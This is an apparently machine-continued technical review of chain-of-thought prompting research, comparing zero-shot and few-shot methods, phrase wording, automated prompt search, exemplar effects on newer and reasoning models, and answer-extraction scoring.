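Kojima and colleagues examined wrong answers from text-davinci-002 on MultiArith to see how its arithmetic reasoning failed. They compared 50 of the wrong answers it gave when prompted with the phrase with all 42 it gave when prompted with eight worked exemplars.

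One study concludes that the instruction tends to make the model add an unnecessary step after it has already found the answer. In one problem, a group of 15 people, including eight children, goes to a restaurant where adult meals cost $5 and children eat free. The model correctly worked out that seven adults would cost $35, then added the eight children to get $43. The evidence for this tendency is weak, since such mistakes made up only five of the 50 errors with the instruction and one of the 42 with worked demonstrations.

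The two prompts differ more in the errors classed as "others", in which the model misunderstood the question, ran out of space or repeated the facts without starting to reason. For example, when 10 of 12 people left a queue and 15 more joined, it restated all three numbers and concluded that 15 people were now in line. Such errors made up 20% of the errors with the "step by step" instruction but only one of the 42 with exemplars. Unlike the instruction, an exemplar shows the model what counts as a step.

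Kojima and colleagues also report that exemplars lead to mistakes when the model puts several operations into one line, as in 5 × 6 + 5 × 6 = 60 + 30 = 90. Calculation errors were 26% of the mistakes with exemplars and 8% with the phrase, but these percentages are misleading because the model made far fewer mistakes overall with exemplars. With the phrase, it gave about 128 wrong answers out of 600, and about ten of those were calculation errors, compared with 11 calculation errors with exemplars. So the model probably miscalculated about equally often with both methods, and exemplars mostly prevented other kinds of mistake.

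### The choice of words

Kojima and colleagues tested 16 phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. Some encouraged reasoning, some discouraged or misdirected it, and some had nothing to do with the question. These are 11 of the results, including one for the prompt with no phrase.

| Phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
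| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| No phrase | 17.7% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

Every phrase that encouraged reasoning gave much higher accuracy than the prompt with no phrase, and none of the other phrases did. Adding extra words after the question was therefore not enough to produce the benefit. The words "step by step" were not enough either, since accuracy fell sharply when the sentence went on to ask for an incorrect answer.

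The result for "First," is the most revealing because it did almost as well as the full sentence without giving an instruction or mentioning thinking. The difference was 1.4 points, or about eight questions. "First," begins a text that is likely to continue with "then" or "next".

Among the phrases that encouraged reasoning, accuracy still ranged from 45.7% to 78.7%, a range wide enough to change a conclusion about the whole method. A test of only "The answer is after the proof" would have shown a gain of 28 points on MultiArith instead of 61. The standard phrase scored highest of those tried on these questions, so some of its lead over the next-best phrases may be luck.

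### Searching for a better phrase

If wording makes this much difference, a computer might find a better phrase than a person can. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system for this called Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. A language model is given a few questions with their answers and proposes instructions that could have led to those answers. APE then tries each instruction on a small sample of questions, drops the ones that score badly and tests the rest on more questions. It can also have the model write variants of the best candidates, but Zhou and colleagues found that this added little. On 24 simple language tasks, the chosen instructions matched or beat those written by people.

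They also used APE to search for zero-shot CoT phrases and reported finding better ones. Later work adopted their phrase "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..."

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting, in which a model writes new phrases based on how well earlier ones scored. Its prompt lists the earlier phrases with their scores, from worst to best, along with a few sample questions and a request for a phrase that would score higher. The model writes up to eight new phrases, OPRO scores them on some training questions, and the results go into the next round's list.

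The best-known phrase from this search is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." PaLM 2-L, a Google base model, scored 80.2% on GSM8K with this phrase, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", 58.8% with APE's phrase and 34.0% with no phrase.

We can't conclude much from the reference to a deep breath. When a different model wrote the phrases, the search arrived at "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%. GPT-4's best suggestion, which proposed to "combine our numerical command and clear thinking", scored only 74.5%. The meanings of these phrases don't explain their ranking. The published list also consists of the phrases with the highest test scores, so those scores are slightly higher than the phrases would get on new questions.

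The standard phrase added 37.8 points, or 82% of the 46.2 that the best phrase added. A phrase that does better on one model can also do worse on another. APE's phrase, found in a search for an improvement on the standard one, scored 13 points below it on PaLM 2-L. The search also needs a capable model to write the phrases. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) ran it for 100 rounds with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and with Gemini Pro, and stresses the limitations of small models in this role.

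### Wording in later models

By 2024 the choice of phrase seemed to matter much less. Sprague and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on seven sets of questions, using four phrases from earlier papers, including the papers that introduced zero-shot CoT, APE and OPRO. The differences were typically small, and no phrase was consistently better than the others.

The test suggests that choosing among sensible phrases is no longer worth much effort. But it covered only one model, and all four phrases encouraged reasoning, so it doesn't show that a model would do equally well after "Don't think. Just feel."

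A larger and more recent study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) told 20 non-reasoning models that they were experts, such as mathematicians or physicists, and should use this expertise to think step by step. On seven tests, adding a role beat both a plain zero-shot prompt and "Let's think step by step" in about two thirds of cases, with gains of up to 44 points.

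This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Khan and colleagues tried several roles in three positions in the prompt and reported only the best combination for each model and test. For most models, this compared the best of six prompts with a single attempt using the standard phrase, and the best of six will often win by luck. They also ran no tests of statistical significance, and they caution against reading much into small gains. Even with this advantage, adding a role from their list changed GSM8K scores by between −1.2 and +4.1 points, with an average gain of about one point.

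The 44-point gain, Gemma 3 12B's rise from 23.2% to 67.3% on AQuA, probably does not reflect better reasoning. AQuA questions have five options, so the lower score is close to guessing, yet the same model solved 85% of GSM8K problems with the same phrase. A model that good at arithmetic word problems should not be guessing at algebra. It is more likely that the scoring program, which took the first text resembling an answer, extracted the wrong answer from many responses, and that the role changed how the model presented its answers.

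The same suspicion applies to the roles that lowered scores. When Khan and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B that it was a poet, it scored 3.9% on AQuA, far worse than guessing. Wrong reasoning alone would rarely produce such a low score, but poems with no clearly marked answer would. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered AQuA scores much less, by at most about six points.

### Why no examples are needed

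Reynolds and McDonell attributed the effect of prompts to how GPT-3 was trained. It had learned to continue text that people had written, and people often write out how they solve a problem. A phrase such as "Let's think step by step" could open such a text, so the most likely continuation is a series of steps. On this view, an instruction serves the same purpose as exemplars.

Reynolds and McDonell's own evidence came from translating French into English. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 did far better with examples than without. Reynolds and McDonell replaced OpenAI's zero-shot prompt with one that labelled the French sentence "French:" and ended with "English:". They measured quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap with a human translation. The larger of two models scored 33.3 with this prompt and no examples, compared with 27.9 for ten examples in OpenAI's format. Adding one example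 to the new prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of the same story. The smaller model scored 23.5 with the new prompt and no examples, compared with 25.1 for ten examples in OpenAI's format. These results support the idea that examples often just identify the task, but translation doesn't require written steps.

Results for base models are better evidence about reasoning than results for instruction-tuned models. With the standard phrase, the original GPT-3 rose from 3.3% to 19.0% on MultiArith, and PaLM 540B and PaLM 2-L both gained more than 30 points on GSM8K, so the phrase can work without instruction tuning. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain the gains, because one of the largest was on last-letter questions that Kojima and colleagues made up from randomly chosen names.

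It is a natural conjecture that this ability comes from solved problems in the training text, but it hasn't been confirmed. Kojima and colleagues note that developers had published little about what their models were trained on. A direct test would train two models on text that differed only in whether it included worked solutions. Neither Kojima and colleagues nor Reynolds and McDonell did this. Kojima and colleagues also suggest that the phrase draws on a general capacity for multi-step reasoning, but the failure on CommonsenseQA and the uneven gains elsewhere are at least as consistent with a narrower ability.

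Later training strengthened the effect. With the same phrase on MultiArith, the original GPT-3 scored 19.0%, the instruction-tuned text-davinci-001 scored 47.8% and its successor text-davinci-002 scored 78.7%. All three were presumably about the same size, so the extra training probably explains the difference, but OpenAI had not disclosed enough to say which part of the training mattered.

According to Sprague and colleagues, by 2024 developers were training models heavily on chains of thought, and models such as Llama 3.1 wrote out their reasoning on suitable problems without being asked. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on GSM8K illustrate this. When Sprague and colleagues told it to answer immediately, it scored 18.5%, compared with 85.4% with zero-shot CoT. When Khan and colleagues gave it the question without forbidding reasoning, it scored 79.9%, and 80.4% when they added "Let's think step by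 step". Across the 20 models Khan and colleagues tested, the phrase added only about one point on average.

This would also explain why wording has come to matter less. If a model reasons step by step without being told to, the choice of phrase can't make much difference. Instruction tuning alone is not enough to explain the change, because text-davinci-002 was instruction-tuned and its accuracy still depended heavily on the phrase. Training on written reasoning is the more likely cause. Flan-PaLM, which had such training, was similarly insensitive to the content of its worked exemplars. A cleaner test would run the same phrases on one model before and after it was trained on chains of thought.

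## The two methods side by side, from GPT-3 to reasoning models

In 2022 few-shot CoT beat zero-shot CoT, but both beat direct answering by a much wider margin. By 2025 adding exemplars to an instruction helped little or not at all for most instruction-tuned models on standard mathematics tests, and it often hurt the performance of reasoning models. The evidence for the change is good, but tests on reasoning models have produced conflicting results, and one of the studies that favours exemplars has a seriously flawed baseline.

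### The 2022 scores, taken apart

The cleanest early comparison is the four-prompt test in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Kojima and colleagues also ran the two zero-shot prompts on PaLM 540B and compared the results with the few-shot scores that Wei and colleagues had published. The few-shot prompts have eight exemplars.

| | GSM8K, text-davinci-002 | MultiArith, text-davinci-002 | GSM8K, PaLM 540B |
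|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot direct answer | 10.4% | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| Few-shot direct answer | 15.6% | 33.8% | 17.9% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 40.7% | 78.7% | 43.0% |
| Few-shot CoT | 48.7% | 93.0% | 56.9% |
| Effect of reasoning, without exemplars | +30.3 | +61.0 | +30.5 |
| Effect of reasoning, with exemplars | +33.1 | +59.2 | +39.0 |
| Effect of exemplars, direct answers | +5.2 | +16.1 | +5.4 |
| Effect of exemplars, with reasoning | +8.0 | +14.3 | +13.9 |
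| Interaction | +2.8 | −1.8 | +8.5 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of exemplars. If $C$ is accuracy with a chain of thought, $D$ is accuracy with a direct answer, and the subscript is the number of exemplars, then

$$I = (C_8 - C_0) - (D_8 - D_0).$$

A positive interaction means that exemplars help more when the model reasons in writing. If it is zero, the two effects simply add up.

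For text-davinci-002, the effects of written reasoning and exemplars nearly add up. Averaged over the two orders of adding them, written reasoning raised accuracy on GSM8K by 31.7 points and exemplars raised it by 6.6. On MultiArith, the averages are 60.1 and 15.2. The interactions, +2.8 on GSM8K and −1.8 on MultiArith, are small enough to be chance. The negative one could also come from a ceiling effect, since few-shot CoT left only 7% of the MultiArith problems unsolved.

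PaLM's interaction of 8.5 points is too large to be chance. When the models were reasoning, exemplars added 13.9 points for PaLM but only 8.0 for text-davinci-002, probably because PaLM is a base model and depends more on examples to show that it should solve a problem and then stop. Exemplars probably also prevent the endless line breaks that the trigger phrase sometimes caused. Sampling several chains from PaLM and taking the most frequent answer narrowed the gap between the two methods to 4.3 points.

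On GSM8K, few-shot CoT needed more than two exemplars to clearly beat the instruction alone. With two, text-davinci-002 scored 41.3%, which is only about eight questions out of 1,319 better. On MultiArith, two exemplars were enough for a lead of 6.1 points. When the exemplars gave only answers, the model scored 15.6% on GSM8K and 33.7% on MultiArith with two, and adding six more left the first score unchanged and raised the second by 0.1 points. Two examples are apparently enough to show the model what an answer looks like, while adding worked solutions continued to help up to eight.

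Kojima and colleagues also tested exemplars combined with the phrase on MultiArith. The combined prompt scored 92.8%, one fewer correct answer than exemplars alone, whereas on GSM8K adding the phrase had gained 2.8 points. So there is little sign that a model given worked exemplars also needs the phrase. Adding exemplars to the phrase helped much more, with the combined prompt beating zero-shot CoT by 10.8 points on GSM8K and 14.1 on MultiArith.

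### Suites where one of the methods is missing

Two sets of arithmetic problems are a narrow basis for ranking the methods, and wider suites are of limited help because most studies ran only one of the methods on them. BIG-Bench Hard would suit a comparison because its 23 tasks range from logic to tracking objects, but when Schaeffer and colleagues tested valid and invalid reasoning on all 23, every prompt contained exemplars. Kojima and colleagues tested the phrase on Date Understanding and on tracking three shuffled objects, two BIG-bench tasks that BIG-Bench Hard also includes, but ran no exemplars on either. Combining the two sets of results would not give a fair comparison, because Schaeffer and colleagues used Codex and Kojima and colleagues used text-davinci-002.

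Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, have the opposite gap, because they tested no exemplars. They gave six models ten zero-shot prompts on questions about common sense, science and medicine, and scored the answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 rose from 0.71 with the bare question to 0.80 with "Let's think step by step" and 0.83 with the phrase that APE had found. But averaged over all six models, the standard phrase raised the score only from 0.49 to 0.51, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. Hebenstreit et al. conclude that the gains from chains of thought are robust across models and datasets. GPT-4's results fit that conclusion, but the gain is hard to see in the average. Each of the six datasets contributed only 33 questions.

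*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) separately tests examples and CoT prompting on tasks that require drawing conclusions from generalisations that allow exceptions, such as that birds fly. An early version of GPT-4o improved by about 16% with examples and about 17% with CoT prompting, so the two methods helped that model about equally. Examples changed the best models' scores very little, apart from a drop of nearly 7% for Claude 3 Opus, but CoT prompting lowered accuracy by an average of 11% among models that had scored above 75% without it. Examples can therefore be the safer choice on this kind of task. The result is weak evidence about arithmetic, where written reasoning has large benefits.

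### Adding exemplars to newer models

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) is the most thorough test of whether exemplars still help. It evaluated instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) and Ministral 8B on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets, with greedy decoding throughout.

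Their first experiment used Wei and colleagues' eight exemplars on GSM8K. The prompt without exemplars did best after they fixed a scoring error that had marked many correct zero-shot answers as wrong. This comparison is uneven, because they did not correct the few-shot scores in it. Their later experiments apply the corrected scoring to every prompt, so those results are more reliable.

These experiments replaced the fixed exemplars with ones chosen from each test's training set. A standard objection to negative results about exemplars is that the exemplars were badly chosen, so the experiments tried seven ways of choosing eight. One picks the problems whose solutions have the most steps. Another, called MMR, balances similarity to the test question against variety among the exemplars. There were also simple baselines, including random choice. For most models, on both tests, all seven did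 about as well as the prompt without exemplars, or worse.

Changing the number of exemplars made little difference either. On GSM8K, four or six exemplars with long solutions beat the zero-shot prompt on two models by about 0.2%, or two or three questions. On MATH, which is harder and leaves the models more room to improve, nearly every few-shot prompt did worse than the zero-shot prompt. Scores already near the maximum could explain why exemplars barely helped on GSM8K, but not why they lowered scores on MATH.

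Another possible objection is that exemplars from 2022 are too simple for a model that can already write better solutions. Cheng and colleagues therefore used solutions written by two stronger models: Qwen2.5-Max, a larger model from the same family as those under test, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose solutions are long and full of checks. One R1 solution, about how long two people need to finish a 360-piece puzzle, includes a check that the question was read correctly. Cheng and colleagues limited the R1 exemplars to four because of their length.

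Cheng and colleagues tried these exemplars on the 7B, 14B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5, and they generally did better than the eight traditional ones. They beat the zero-shot prompt in only a few cases, such as when the 72B model was given six exemplars from Qwen2.5-Max on MATH. The models also did not imitate the way R1 checks its own work.

### What the study compared

Every prompt in the study, with or without exemplars, contained the instruction "Please reason step by step". The instruction followed each exemplar's question as well as the test question, so a prompt with eight exemplars contained it nine times. The experiments therefore compare an instruction with the same instruction plus exemplars, although the title claims that zero-shot can be stronger than few-shot. They do not include few-shot CoT as Wei and colleagues designed it, where only the worked solutions show the model that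 it should reason.

The result is still informative when compared with the 2022 scores. For text-davinci-002, adding eight exemplars to "Let's think step by step" raised GSM8K accuracy from 40.7% to 51.5%. For most models that Cheng and colleagues tested, adding exemplars to an instruction had a negligible effect on accuracy. The models and wording differ, but the gain from adding exemplars shrank considerably in three years.

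On these models, a prompt with exemplars and no instruction might do just as well as the instruction does. Adding this missing condition would probably not change the comparison much, because recent models usually reason on mathematics problems without being asked. However, exemplars can also override a model's default behavior. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this happened to Ministral 8B, which seemed to imitate the simple solutions in its exemplars and performed worse as a result.

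### Do models ignore their exemplars?

Cheng and colleagues attribute their results to strong models largely ignoring the exemplars and attending to the instruction. They offer two kinds of evidence for this, one much stronger than the other.

The better evidence comes from experiments that corrupted the exemplars by replacing half the tokens of each solution with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word with "XXX". In most cases accuracy hardly fell, and the 72B model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced than with intact exemplars. In 2022, by contrast, text-davinci-002 lost about half its GSM8K accuracy when the steps in its exemplars were merely out of order.

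So the newer models do not depend on the content of the solutions. However, even the worst corruption left the exemplars' questions and all nine copies of the instruction in place. Those alone could be enough to indicate that the task was to solve a mathematics problem in steps. The experiment therefore shows that the solutions are unnecessary when an instruction is present, but not that the model ignores them.

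The other evidence is a set of attention maps. When a transformer produces a token, each attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information it takes from each one. In the main text, Cheng and colleagues show the map for a single head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B on one randomly chosen GSM8K question. The weights are low on the exemplars and higher on the instruction and the test question.

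This is weak support for a claim about how strong models work in general. One head is a tiny part of one fairly small model. A head in the last layer may also put little weight on the exemplars because earlier layers have already copied the relevant information into the question's tokens. The appendix partly addresses this with maps of all the layers on both tests, but the maps average the heads within each layer, so a single head that puts high weight on the exemplars might not show up. Low attention weights can also have a large effect. A more direct test would be to block attention to the exemplars and check whether the answers change.

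Another figure in the same appendix suggests that the answers would change. Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same on GSM8K with eight exemplars as with none. It got 91 questions wrong with both prompts, 92 wrong only without exemplars, and 91 wrong only with them. Exemplars therefore changed whether the answer was right on 183 questions, about one in seven. Because decoding was greedy, random sampling can't explain this. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to subtle effects of the exemplars on the model's internal activations, which is hard to reconcile with the model ignoring them. But any extra text might have the same effect, so the figure does not show that the model learned anything useful from the exemplars.

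*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes similar experiments with noisy exemplars but concludes that models do take reasoning patterns from the prompt, rely on them more as the number of exemplars grows, and produce less stable output when the exemplars are poor. The two results are compatible if exemplars influence how a model reasons without usually making it more accurate. This would also explain why exemplars from stronger models did better than traditional ones in Cheng and colleagues' tests, since the exemplars' quality could not matter if models ignored them.

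### Where exemplars still help

Three of the weaker models that Cheng and colleagues tested (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B) gained significantly from exemplars, even with the instruction present and the scoring corrected. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B did best without exemplars.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2024 did not need the demonstrations that 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 needed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so many written solutions that they no longer need any in the prompt. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the earlier finding that the wording of the instruction has also come to matter less.

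It also suggests that exemplars should remain useful for base models, which Cheng and colleagues excluded because their output was too erratic. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) supports this, reporting that reasoning scores were particularly sensitive to demonstrations. On a 500-question version of MATH, both the quality and the length of the worked solutions could change a score substantially, for the developers' own base models and for other open ones. Longer solutions generally helped.

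They nevertheless switched to zero-shot prompts for harder problems, such as competition programming and olympiad mathematics, because worked solutions can restrict how long the model reasons. But GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so much worse without exemplars that their zero-shot scores were of little use for judging them. Even in late 2026, neither method measures every base model fairly.

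Exemplars can also help when they contain something the model needs but would not reliably produce by itself. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) tests this with scientific problems that require a formula. In one experiment, some prompts had ten exemplars with full derivations from the same task as the test question. Others had ten derivations from different tasks in the same field, or ten problems with answers but no derivations. The table gives accuracy in the experiment's five cases.

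| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 88.3% | 66.0% | 85.0% | 71.2% | 55.3% |
| Ten bare answers | 72.7% | 59.8% | 85.2% | 72.5% | 68.7% |
| Ten derivations, other tasks | 77.5% | 62.2% | 85.6% | 69.2% | 66.9% |
| Ten derivations, same task | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.6% |

With derivations for the same task, the problem was almost completely solved, because they contain the formula and the model only has to put in new numbers. Derivations for other tasks also show the model how to reason in writing, but on average they were no better than no exemplars. The paper says they lower accuracy below the zero-shot score. This is true in three of the five cases, but in the fifth they raised accuracy by 11.6 points.

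These results are evidence that exemplars teach more than format, since derivations for the same task worked better than derivations for other tasks. On GSM8K, a recent model can already do every step, so an exemplar has nothing comparable to add. But an exemplar that supplies the formula also changes the test, which then measures only whether the model can apply the formula and not whether it would have recalled it.

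### Why reasoning models may be different

With a reasoning model the comparison changes, because the bare question already elicits a chain of thought and exemplars have to improve on that.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of one such model. Its developers first used reinforcement learning to train a version called R1-Zero. The model tried many answers, and the training strengthened whatever had led to good ones. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning stood between the right markers, not on the content of the reasoning. The training prompt contained the question and a short description of the format, with no exemplars. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

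R1 itself went through further stages, including training on some worked examples of reasoning. Its developers list as a limitation that "few-shot prompting consistently degrades its performance", and they advise users to describe the problem directly, specify the output format and leave out examples.

Later papers often cite this remark, but the developers give no figures with it and do not say which tests or exemplars they used. "Consistently" is also hard to assess because their own results include a reading benchmark, DROP, labelled "3-shot". They do suggest that human solutions might be a poor model to follow because they often leave out reflection and checking, which the developers regard as important parts of reasoning. Their argument is about training, but it applies just as well to exemplars in a prompt.

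OpenAI gives similar advice but is less strict about exemplars. Its *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for developers who use models such as o3 and o4-mini, says that telling these models to "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes hurt. This agrees with the result that the phrase left o3 Mini's GPQA score unchanged. The guide recommends trying a prompt without exemplars first, then adding a few if the output has complex requirements, as long as they match the instructions closely.

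OpenAI's guide for a later model, *Using GPT-5.5*, goes further in the same direction. It recommends describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. According to the guide, old prompts often specify the process in too much detail because earlier models needed it, and this can now narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical. Neither guide publishes measurements to support its advice, so readers can't tell how much a bad prompt worsens the results. The advice is still reasonable to take seriously, because OpenAI sees a great deal of use of its models.

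### Controlled tests that find harm

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested exemplars on reasoning models under conditions that should have favoured the exemplars. They used three Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The exemplars were long solutions by R1. For each test question, a program retrieved the most similar ones from a collection of 114,000. The two DeepSeek models had already learned from the same kind of text.

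Accuracy still fell for all five models on both tests. On AIME 2025, one exemplar lowered it by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, accuracy fell by 1 to 5% with one exemplar and 4 to 8% with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a single score is unreliable, but a decline that appears in every model and grows with the number of exemplars is unlikely to be due to chance.

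Wang and colleagues propose two reasons. The first is that a model confuses the test question with a similar exemplar and copies steps that do not apply. The second is that it fails to see which part of the method would carry over. They illustrate the second with a problem about choosing chairs so that no three in a row are chosen. The exemplar ruled out adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly applied that rule to the test question.

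Their illustration of copying is less convincing. The test question asks about numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The exemplar split the same digits into two groups with sums of about 18, and the model's answer stated that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct if each digit appears once, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a mistake. The digits add up to 36, so the two sums must differ by an even number, and by at most 16. Divisibility by 11 requires the difference to be a multiple of 11, so it must be 0. The model may still have reached this step by imitation, and it may have failed to account for the last digit having to be even.

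Length could also explain part of the harm, since three solutions by R1 make a very long prompt. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let the model reason with one exemplar in the prompt, then removed the exemplar before the model answered. This recovered some but not all of the lost accuracy, which suggests that exemplars do part of their harm when the model gives its final answer.

They then had models use the exemplars indirectly. The model first compared the exemplar with the test question, then noted which methods might carry over, and finally solved the question with only those notes in view. This procedure raised the score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME 2025, and that of the reasoning model o1-mini by 2.7 points. A version with an added round of self-correction raised the 7B DeepSeek model's score by 12.0 points compared with giving it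 the question alone. So the exemplars contained useful information that the models failed to use when they saw the solutions in full. Some of the gain may come from calling the model several times for each question.

Smaller results on other tasks are similar. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning about situations in which some everyday rules no longer hold. A 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly without exemplars and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. Most other models also did worse with exemplars, so the effect is not limited to reasoning models. In *CODE-DITING* (2025), models judged whether code did what it was supposed to do. The 1.5B and 7B versions of R1 did best with the plainest prompt, and more elaborate prompts often lowered their accuracy.

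### A test that finds exemplars help

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested DeepSeek's smaller R1 models on six sets of mathematics problems, giving them the question alone, the question with "Let's think step by step", or the question with five worked exemplars. They report that CoT prompting improved accuracy in 72% of cases. These are the results for four of the models.

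| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 7B, bare question | 35.7% | 29.4% | 6.7% |
| R1 7B, zero-shot CoT | 69.6% | 65.8% | 6.7% |
| R1 7B, few-shot CoT | 81.1% | 67.2% | 20.0% |
| R1 8B, bare question | 78.2% | 64.3% | 36.7% |
| R1 8B, zero-shot CoT | 79.4% | 68.4% | 3.3% |
| R1 8B, few-shot CoT | 69.1% | 66.7% | 23.3% |
| R1 14B, bare question | 82.9% | 35.3% | 6.7% |
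| R1 14B, zero-shot CoT | 82.2% | 61.5% | 13.3% |
| R1 14B, few-shot CoT | 89.8% | 72.1% | 33.0% |
| R1 32B, bare question | 82.7% | 42.3% | 10.0% |
| R1 32B, zero-shot CoT | 92.0% | 75.6% | 13.3% |
| R1 32B, few-shot CoT | 83.2% | 79.0% | 43.3% |

Some of the gains are very large. Five exemplars more than quadrupled the 32B model's AIME score, and a single exemplar raised it even further, to 56.7%. Ge and colleagues argue that exemplars help a reasoning model by keeping it from overthinking and second-guessing itself. The 32B model wrote phrases such as "Wait" or "let me double-check" an average of 414 times per AIME problem when given only the question, and fewer than three times with five exemplars.

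The baseline scores suggest a different explanation. With the bare question, the 8B model scored 36.7% on AIME and 64.3% on MATH, while the 32B model scored 10.0% and 42.3%. A model four times as large, trained on the same kind of data, should not do so much worse. Ge and colleagues used one template for the 8B model, which is built on Llama, and another for the other three, which are built on Qwen. The Llama template put the question between the labels "User" and "Assistant", much like the prompt DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. The Qwen template used "Question" and "Answer", which looks more like an exam sheet than a conversation.

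The second template probably failed to start the models' normal reasoning. With the bare question, many responses on MATH contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking. Hundreds of repetitions of "Wait" look like a model stuck in a loop, which greedy decoding makes more likely. The 8B model averaged only 60 such phrases per AIME problem. On GSM8K and the other two easy sets, Ge and colleagues also cut off each response at 2,048 tokens, which penalises a model that reasons at length.

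If so, the exemplars mostly made up for a bad prompt. The 8B model, whose baseline looks normal, scored 13.4 points lower on AIME and 9.1 lower on GSM8K with exemplars, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. The difference in base model could also explain the different results, and a 30-problem test is weak evidence for any one comparison, including the claim that a single exemplar is best. Rerunning the Qwen-based models with their training template would resolve most of this uncertainty.

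The evidence that exemplars help reasoning models is better when the task depends on a convention. Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, had models sort Amazon reviews into five classes from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". The full R1 model scored 76.8% without exemplars, 81.1% with five and 91.3% with 30, but only 82.6% with 50. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also improved, from 71.3% to 86.6% with 40 exemplars.

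These exemplars contained only a review and its label, with the explanation field left empty, so they are not few-shot CoT. They could help because examples can show a model where a particular group of annotators drew the line between "Positive" and "Strongly Positive", which it can't work out by reasoning alone. The result contradicts the claim that few-shot prompting always harms R1, and it fits OpenAI's advice to add examples when the output has special requirements.

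## Reading the answer and choosing the baseline prompt

Every accuracy score depends on two choices that have little to do with how well a model reasons: the rule for picking the final answer out of the model's text, and the baseline prompt used to measure the gain. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, adding "Let's think step by step" either raised accuracy on one test by 42.1 points or lowered it by 2.0, depending only on the few words used to ask for the answer.

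### Where the answer is in the text

A model shown worked exemplars usually copies their closing phrase, "The answer is", while zero-shot CoT needs a second prompt to get the answer in a known place. Kojima and colleagues therefore extracted answers differently for the two methods. For zero-shot prompts, the program took the first item in the right format after the second prompt. For few-shot prompts, it took the first such item after "The answer is", or searched backwards from the end of the output if the phrase was missing.

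Using two rules was reasonable because the answer is in a different place in each case. It should be the first number after the words "the answer (arabic numerals) is" but the last number in a worked solution, where the first number is usually copied from the question.

The details of such rules can still decide whether an answer counts as correct. Amazon Science's *auto-cot*, the code for a method that generates exemplars automatically, includes a scoring program adapted from Kojima and colleagues' program. The adapted version recognises "The answer is" only with a capital T, so it uses the backwards search when a model writes "So the answer is 12". If it finds nothing in the right format, it records a blank, which counts as wrong.

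It also deletes commas before looking for numbers, so that it reads 330,000 as one number. In one of the sample outputs that Kojima and colleagues published, the correct answer was 6 and GPT-2 wrote "6,8,12,16" and so on up to 64. The first number is 6, but deleting the commas turns the whole list into one very large number. They rightly marked the answer wrong, but the rule as they described it would have counted it as correct.

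The Amazon Science code shuffles the answer options for Date Understanding because the correct option always comes first in the original file. Without the shuffling, a model would have been marked correct whenever it answered "A or B".

### What the second prompt changes

The model responds to the second prompt by writing new text rather than just locating an answer, and this text may not agree with its reasoning. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* includes several examples of this in its sample outputs. One StrategyQA question asks whether Mickey Mouse is hypothetically unlikely to buy something from the online shop Zazzle. The model reasoned that he was unlikely to, which makes the answer "yes". It then ran out of space, and after the second prompt it answered "No".

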